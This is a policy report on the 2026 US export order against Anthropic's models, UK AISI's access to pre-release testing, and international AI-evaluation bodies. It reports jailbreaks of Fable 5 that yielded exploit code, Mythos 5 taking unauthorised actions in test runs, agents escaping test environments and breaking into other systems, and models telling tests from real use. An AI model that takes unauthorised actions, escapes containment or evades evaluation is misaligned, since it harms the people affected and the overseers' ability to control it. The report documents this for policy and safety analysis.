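On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to transfer it to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters from a copy of the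 letter.

Lutnick did not explain what had alarmed him. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

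UK AISI had also found a jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), announced on 9 June that his team had extracted harmful answers to single questions within hours of getting access. After two more days, the team could sometimes make the model use software tools to carry out several steps of an attack. The Stack could not establish whether this work influenced the order, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the Wall Street Journal had named the Amazon report as the cause. Anthropic's later account agrees with the Journal's, so the British testers probably did not trigger the order. But developers that have seen officials shut down a model over a reported jailbreak may be less willing to invite testers who publish their findings.

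#### The legal basis

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. They allow the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

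The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States legally exports it to that person's home country. If Anthropic shows controlled technology to a French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, that counts as an export to France.

It is much less clear that a foreign customer who chats with a model receives an export. The customer gets answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology counts as a release only if it reveals the technology itself, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

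The government's best argument for the order is the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules on deemed exports already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled.

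#### Why the models went off for everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government had a reasonable case for acting fast, since it could lift a suspension within days, whereas nobody could undo a serious attack on a power grid. But the order did not fit Lutnick's stated worry well. It covered a Canadian nurse as well as a Chinese intelligence officer, and Anthropic already refused to serve China. The government could argue that every foreign account had to be closed because the officer might pose as the nurse, but he could just as easily pose as an American, and the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

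Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated other models against the same standard and whether it had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their 12 questions. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

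Lutnick cut foreigners off from an internet service by sending a letter, though his authority to do so was doubtful. Farrell and Newman had thought American institutions could not do this.

### How allies reacted

Before the order, Anthropic had let about 200 institutions in 15 countries use Mythos Preview, the earlier model, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Allied governments had begun to rely on such models for their defence, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access to the new ones had set back their cyber capabilities.

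European politicians who agree on little else demanded technology that their own countries control. They included Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and two leaders of the nationalist right, Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Many of those who complained avoided naming the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

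The House of Lords debated the order on 16 June, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the transcript. The minister stressed that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to test both models before release. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted Britain to train its own model, which he thought would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister preferred to invest in things other countries would need from Britain, such as new kinds of chip. One peer defended the Americans, saying they had acted urgently on a security flaw using the legislation they had.

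Another peer pointed out that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards and Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. That power would let Britain keep a model off the British market, but it would not have helped in June, because no British law can make an American company break an American export order.

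### How access returned

On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described these organisations as American. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide the next day.

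Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company conceded that the classifier would also flag more harmless programming work. It still maintained that the original jailbreak had been minor, citing its own tests, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to the company, CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

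The direct harm to safety research was a gap of about two and a half weeks in which outside researchers could not study Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access for two weeks while the company was trying to repair the safeguards. UK AISI had finished its pre-release tests before the order. But the order applied to all foreigners, and neither government announced an exemption for British officials.

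The institute resumed its work on Mythos 5 and found in late July tests that the model sometimes took unauthorised actions. It recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent), according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. So the June order at most delayed British research on the model.

The settlement may have mattered more than the gap. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, computing power for its research, and reports on misuse before publication. It made no matching promise to Britain, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. Lutnick also noted in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of the two models. These terms did not forbid Anthropic from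 sharing models with British testers, but they gave American officials more say over when others would see them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. The Financial Times broke the story, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. American organisations got access. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit.

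Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed in a September letter to Liam Byrne, the chairman of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On 7 September, Byrne had complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members would be away. He wanted a reply by 15 September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

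De Zoete's letter suggests that Anthropic had not singled Britain out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

British testers could still study Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, and try to break its safeguards. But they could learn less about what the model could do without those safeguards, and they had missed the period before launch when Anthropic could most easily act on their findings.

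OpenAI, by contrast, let UK AISI test its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, shortly before release, and both de Zoete and the Cabinet Office mentioned this when asked about Anthropic. If there was a general American policy against British pre-release testing in late August, OpenAI either did not follow it or had permission. Anthropic may have made its own decision about Mythos 5.1, perhaps out of caution after the events of June, but it has not publicly explained itself.

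Politico reported the White House request on 24 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An anonymous senior official defended the request on the grounds that the developers were American companies, and said it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

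That claim is hard to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, which looks inconsistent with it, but American agencies could have reviewed each model first and then allowed UK AISI to test it before launch. In that case, the request would have been an old practice that British testers noticed only when an American review ran late.

Politico's report also came two days after OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models, including Claude Opus 5.5. British officials could use these models like anyone else. For models already on sale, the request could only have blocked special access, such as access to versions with weaker safeguards.

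Some later reports treat the White House's request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says so directly. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, gives the same sequence but dates the request to the end of September. The sequence and the date cannot both be right, because Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The White House may have made an earlier request that nobody reported at the time. Without evidence of one, Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is confirmed, but its cause is unknown.

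The evidence for the request is weaker than de Zoete's letter, because the claim began with unnamed sources and neither company confirmed it to ITPro. Reuters noted, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that British ministers have never confirmed that UK AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Still, the request probably happened, since an American official anonymously defended it and the British government later talked publicly about its efforts to keep access.

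Kommersant also mentioned Donald Trump's remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Nobody in Washington seems to have accused UK AISI's staff of bad work or disloyalty, but such a remark from a president can make it awkward for an American company to be seen cooperating with a foreign government's testers.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's spokespeople did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that his government had worked closely with Washington to keep Britain's access and that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest models.

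The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model did not prove that access to their models had resumed.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had been able to talk to technology executives. Neither account explains which argument persuaded the Americans or whether Britain offered anything in return. Other events may also have helped. On the Friday before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw signs that the American attitude to AI safety was softening more generally.

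Narayan was cautious about how permanent the outcome would be and argued that Britain should build more of the technology itself. He had reason to worry about access for uses other than testing. Two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, so a future order like June's could interrupt the government's own repairs.

### Access since October

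On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised trusted access to their models for a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect disease outbreaks and develop vaccines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, and the access lets it use the models but includes no promise of tests before release. Still, neither company seems to have been avoiding the British government by then.

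The best evidence that testing works again is from 1 December, when UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both had completed the institute's hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, the models ran without the usual safeguards against helping attackers, so the British testers evidently had more access than an ordinary customer. They planned to run the test on other companies' models too. No comparable British result for Mythos 5.1 seems to be public.

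Neither government appears to have published a written guarantee of access. In October Reuters still described the agreements with developers as voluntary. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that UK AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggested work that depends on it less, such as helping British AI-testing companies meet common standards. The institute has some written agreements, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that it lists among its featured work. But an American export order would override even a formal promise from a developer. A lasting guarantee would have to come from Washington, and a later administration could withdraw it.

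### Would a short delay have been enough?

The American official justified going first on the grounds that the companies are American, but security is a better argument. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If British testers receive it on the same day as CAISI, American agencies have no time to find and repair flaws in their own systems before another government can look for them. A thief could also break into the testers' offices, and withdrawing access later would not erase what the thief had learned.

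Testing can also be dangerous. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded in Mythos 5 happened during a British test. If an American model escaped from a British laboratory and attacked a hospital in Ohio, American voters would expect their own government to have checked the model first.

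An American head start would address much of this concern, and its effect on British testing would depend on its length. If a developer finished a model 30 days before launch and the American review took 10, UK AISI would have 20 days left. It found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within hours and a more serious one after two more days, so 20 days would be enough to find useful problems and for the developer to fix them. If the American review took all 30 days, the British findings would arrive after the public had the model. The White House reportedly asked developers to wait until its review was over, and no deadline for that review has been reported.

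A head start does much less to prevent a model's theft or escape, because a badly secured laboratory is as dangerous on day 11 as on day 1. American officials worried about those risks could ask for inspections, or insist that British testers use the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch the tests and stop them. They may have discussed such conditions in private, but they announced none when they made the request or when they dropped it 17 days later. That makes it harder to believe that British security was their main concern.

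A long review would also use up time that defenders need. UK AISI has found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. British companies therefore have perhaps half a year after a dangerous model launches before anyone can download a similar one. A ten-day wait for British testers would leave companies most of that time to prepare, while a three-month wait would use up about half of it.

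## The network of AI safety institutes and the international safety report

UK AISI's access to American models depends on one foreign government and a few companies. Two larger projects depend on many countries: the Network of government testing bodies and the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both came out of the first AI summits, and both then faced an American administration that wanted less talk of safety. The United States stayed in the Network, whose members now mostly write about how to measure AI, but withheld its support from the 2026 report, which still discussed biological weapons and loss of control.

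### How the Network began

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine countries and the European Commission joined. The United States was the first chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American standards body ANSI. The members chose three initial subjects: the risks of synthetic content such as faked video, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The US Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million in funding for research on synthetic content.

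The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out to build a common technical understanding of AI risks and ways to reduce them. The founders planned to share results from their domestic tests, test models together, and find common ways of interpreting the results. They qualified every plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member that did very little would not be breaking a promise.

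Two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

American policy had clearly changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. Governments there considered three statements, covering AI's effects on society, on work and on autonomous weapons, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. The United States and Britain signed none of them, while dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed the main declaration. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain could not agree to all of it and would join only initiatives that served its national interest, according to BBC reporting relayed in Charter 97's *UK And US Refuse To Sign International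 AI Declaration*.

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He also warned that partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes never pay off in the long term, which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* took as a jibe at China. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who helped write the International AI Safety Report, had some sympathy with Vance. He said in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Vance was partly reacting to the idea that making AI safer meant shutting it down. But Kapoor worried that companies would take greater risks if governments openly disavowed safety.

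Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, turned the American institute into CAISI. He asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

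Both institutes kept looking for dangerous capabilities. Both governments had decided to treat severe AI risks as a matter of national security, which probably helped protect the institutes' budgets. This policy may also have made their findings harder to share, because governments often keep security findings secret even from friendly countries.

### Three joint tests

The members published a joint test at each of three early meetings, in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), and the United States played a smaller part each time.

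| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, some open-weight and some closed |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine |
| Subjects | General knowledge, invented answers, ability in several languages | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, cyberattacks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyberattacks |
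| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| American part | Joint leader | Advice and analysis for the cyber strand | None |

The first test, a pilot, mainly showed that small changes in method can greatly affect results, so the members had a reason to agree on methods before comparing scores.

The second test examined whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. The participants translated 699 English prompts into nine languages. Of these prompts, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property and crime. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, the French Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. As in the later agent exercise, a model graded the answers and people checked the grades.

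*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were usually somewhat weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They worked best on intellectual property and worst against jailbreaks. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Singapore ran the prompts only once in most languages, and few people checked each language's answers, so the ranking of languages is much less reliable than the general pattern.

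The cyber strand was larger. Britain had Mistral Large make about 130,000 attempts at a set of French questions and 800 at Cybench, a public collection of hacking tasks. The United States contributed advice and analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But Vij and colleagues do not list the American institute among the participants in the language strand. The network's members published these results on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, so they had probably divided the work before he could influence it.

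The third test, the agent exercise, produced worse safety results. Agents passed only about 40 percent of the fraud and leakage tasks in English. Seah and colleagues found that the best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other, compared with a best of about 99 percent in the earlier conversational test. The models and tasks also differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The two models used as judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

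In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open-weight models and varied settings such as the amount of text an agent could process. Doubling that limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. More worryingly, the agents encountered faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the agents could do. A national institute could have found these faults alone, but it is less likely to check its own equipment so thoroughly when nobody else is using it.

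The United States took no part in this test but sent representatives to the directors' meeting in Vancouver where the members published the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya, which contributed to the test, is not on the department's list of attendees.

The test went ahead without the Americans partly because Britain and Singapore did not need their equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each institute's role in all three tests and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The Network could carry on without the Americans because two such leaders remained, but it would have much more trouble replacing Singapore or Britain.

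The Network published three joint tests in eight months, then went more than a year without publishing another. Adan and colleagues found none published after July 2025, five months before the Network changed its name, so the new name cannot have caused the tests to stop. The members may have run others in private, or wanted to write up what they had learned before starting again.

### From testing to advice about testing

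CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. They gave the Network its present name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only in the old name, and the ministers and officials in it talk about trust and adoption.

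In January 2026, participants in the second and third tests issued full reports with the Network's new name on the cover, but they still called themselves AI safety institutes and described their work as safety testing.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. These are sensible rules that any government would probably accept.

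The members left open whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. Suppose an AI model answers 80 percent of the questions in a virology exam. A risk model would explain which steps in making a weapon the AI model could now help with and who could use that help. Without one, the score measures only knowledge of virology. Some members pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. This is true, but the group had issued a joint statement on risk assessment when it was founded.

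In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST describes CAISI's continued participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. The administration evidently chose to claim this part of Biden's AI policy as its own.

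In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first full guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that outside evaluators who run existing automated tests score every model in the same way, though they may adjust the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. It also recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. This comparison matters because the judge models in the joint tests were often wrong.

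Much of the guidance builds on a document that NIST released as a draft, open for public comment until the end of March 2026. American officials have therefore had considerable influence on the Network's methods since they stopped taking part in its published tests.

The founders' four areas of work look rather different two years later.

| Topic | Founding plan, November 2024 | Work since the renaming |
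|---|---|---|
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | The science of evaluation |
| Testing | Joint tests and shared results from tests at home | No published joint test, but agreed practices for testers |
| Guidance | Shared approaches to interpreting tests | Advice on choosing and running automated tests |
| Inclusion | Help for countries at all levels of development | The same ten members, with public guidance for anyone who wants it |

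The most important change is in the guidance. In 2024 the members wanted a shared approach to interpreting tests, but in 2026 they explicitly left interpretation out. Two institutes can now follow the same instructions, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. That disagreement matters most when a government has to decide whether to warn its companies about a model or ask the developer to delay it.

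Progress on inclusion is mixed. Kenya moved from checking answers in the second test to writing new tasks in the third, but according to published accounts it has never run a model. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position has a say in what a test contains but still lacks the means to conduct one. Poverty can't fully explain this, because Canada has not run models in the joint tests either.

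### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the report after the Bletchley summit. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

More than 30 people write the international safety report. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of nominees from governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers accept the comments they think appropriate. If experts disagree, the rules described in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) call for the writers to explain why and allow them to include dissenting views. The writers make no policy recommendations.

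No member of the report's panel has a veto. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content, and that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. At the United Nations climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that dislikes a chapter of the AI safety report cannot remove it, but can argue with the writers or withdraw.

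### What the United States did about the 2026 edition

In July 2025 the American government still had a nominee on the panel. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, among nominees from 30 countries. The panel in the published edition has nominees from 29 of those countries, all but the United States.

According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's questions about the decision, and the administration does not seem to have explained it in public. The administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so the refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies and had little to do with the text. Officials may also have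 disliked the text. Their comments on drafts suggest that somebody in Washington took the report seriously for at least part of the year.

The practical loss was small. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and other American universities helped write the 2026 edition, and reviewers at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent comments. The writers relied mainly on existing research, much of it public. A survey like this can keep its evidence without a government's endorsement, though politicians in that country may find the conclusions easier to ignore.

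Bengio had narrowed the new report's scope, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. He wanted to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The Trump administration had little interest in AI bias or climate change, so the narrower scope also removed two possible objections, but it did not keep American support.

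The International AI Safety Report still covers the hardest subjects, with chapters on cyberattacks and loss of control. It says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss dangerous abilities before release.

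The United States has not avoided every international survey of AI. Bengio also leads the United Nations panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Mila, its members do not recommend policies either, so that politicians will not treat their work as partisan. Brookings reports that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, attended when they presented their first findings in the summer of 2026 and spoke about adoption and economic growth. Sending an adviser to give a speech commits a government to much less than supporting a report, but it suggests that Washington had no general rule against working with Bengio or scientific panels.

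### China's place in the two projects

China has never belonged to the Network. The Biden administration founded it without China, so Trump did not cause China's absence. China has since set up its own safety association. The Network's members have nevertheless tested models in Mandarin, with Singapore and Australia running the prompts.

China has a regular place in the International AI Safety Report. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was its nominee to the report's panel in July 2025, and China is still on the panel in the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University, are senior advisers.

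Only the 2025 edition had the support of both the American and Chinese governments. China's involvement does not seem to be why the United States withdrew from the next one. The United States had supported the 2025 edition with China on the panel, and nobody in the administration seems to have given China as the reason. The obstacle to including both countries is clearer in the Network, where CAISI takes part to counter authoritarian influence, by which it surely means China above all. Other members would find it very hard to invite a Chinese institute without losing the American one.

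### Did the technical mandate protect the work?

The Network's narrow mandate probably helped keep the United States in it. American officials could defend a measurement group as a way to spread American methods, and NIST did so in almost those words. They would have had more trouble defending a body that decided which models were safe, because Lutnick had asked CAISI to resist foreign regulation. British and Singaporean officials also had useful work to do with the Americans.

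The more suspicious reading is that the other members gave up the hardest subjects to keep them there. The 2026 guidance seems to support this, since it leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how likely a model is to misbehave or how much it helps people carry out dangerous or difficult tasks. The members had worked on the first two in 2025, so they had material to draw on.

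But some of these omissions are weak evidence of a concession to Washington. NIST's own draft covers agents, and the members refer readers to it for advice on them, so American officials can hardly have insisted on keeping agents out of the guidance. The members explain, more convincingly, that the first guidance should cover automated tests because new evaluators will probably begin with those. According to the AI Security Institute, they have promised to give agents particular attention in later work. Canada's contribution to the same series discusses which details about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers evaluators should keep secret, so those dangers were not a taboo subject.

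The decisions to drop "safety" from the name, to stop short of interpreting results and to leave risk models as an open question fit the suspicious reading better, because all three make it harder for a foreign government to use the Network's work against an American company. But no public account of the negotiations exists, and the other members may have wanted the same things. According to Lawfare, the G7 governments more widely scaled back their earlier concern with AI safety in favour of talk about prosperity. Britain had refused to sign in Paris and renamed its own institute before the Americans renamed theirs.

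It is also unclear what the other members gained by keeping the United States in the Network. They did not need it for the joint tests, which relied largely on models anyone could download. They would need American consent to test the most advanced models together before release, and Britain's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 suggests that this could easily be refused. The Network has published no joint test of an unreleased American model.

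## The NeurIPS sanctions rule and the Chinese boycott

The Network has never included China, so Chinese and American AI safety researchers mostly have to meet elsewhere, often at ordinary scientific conferences. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS. In March 2026 its organisers published a rule that seemed to bar Huawei and many other Chinese organisations from submitting papers. Chinese scientific associations called for a boycott, and within four days the organisers had apologised and narrowed the rule. China's largest scientific association still kept its own penalties, which fell on Chinese scholars.

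### Why a general AI conference matters to safety research

NeurIPS began in 1987, and a non-profit foundation in California runs it. About 25,000 people attended in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2015, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Authors submit papers each spring, and other researchers review them without knowing who wrote them. In 2025 the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, about a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Computer scientists value a NeurIPS paper much as biologists value one in a leading journal, so publishing there helps them get jobs and promotions.

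Most of these papers have nothing to do with severe risks. But safety researchers use the same methods and depend on the same reviewers as the rest of the field, so a rule about who may submit applies to a paper on better safeguards as much as to one on drug design. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also asks every author to consider whether the work could injure people or create security vulnerabilities, and refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

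Exchange at a conference is shallower than UK AISI's work on unreleased models because it concerns published papers that anyone can read, which should also make it easier to defend. A Chinese student can question an American author at her poster for twenty minutes without their governments having to negotiate anything first.

Some researchers go further and write papers together. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 141 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3 percent of the total, with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. These cover every subject, so the number on safety must be much smaller. Totals for the whole field vary with the database. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) uses Georgetown University data showing more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, while MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites 64,325 between 2010 and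 2021. In both counts, the US and China produced more joint papers than any other pair of countries. But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that collaboration on AI between the two countries had peaked in 2019.

### From the handbook to the apology

The organisers released their 2026 handbook on Monday 23 March. Under a new clause, NeurIPS would not accept or publish submissions from anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list), or from anyone it reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with them. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the wording. The handbook also linked to a Treasury search tool that covers other lists too.

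NeurIPS had applied similar restrictions before, but usually case by case, just before publishing an accepted paper. UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, said the clause made compliance with sanctions a condition of submission for the first time.

On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional body for Chinese computer scientists, condemned the clause for politicising academic exchange. It asked all Chinese computing researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct their mistake. The threat was serious because Chinese universities often use the list to judge their staff and students.

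The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott the next day, announcing that it would take NeurIPS off its own list. Unlike the CCF, it attached no condition (HK01, *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of such societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into science. It warned that academics would despise any conference tainted by "political sycophancy" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

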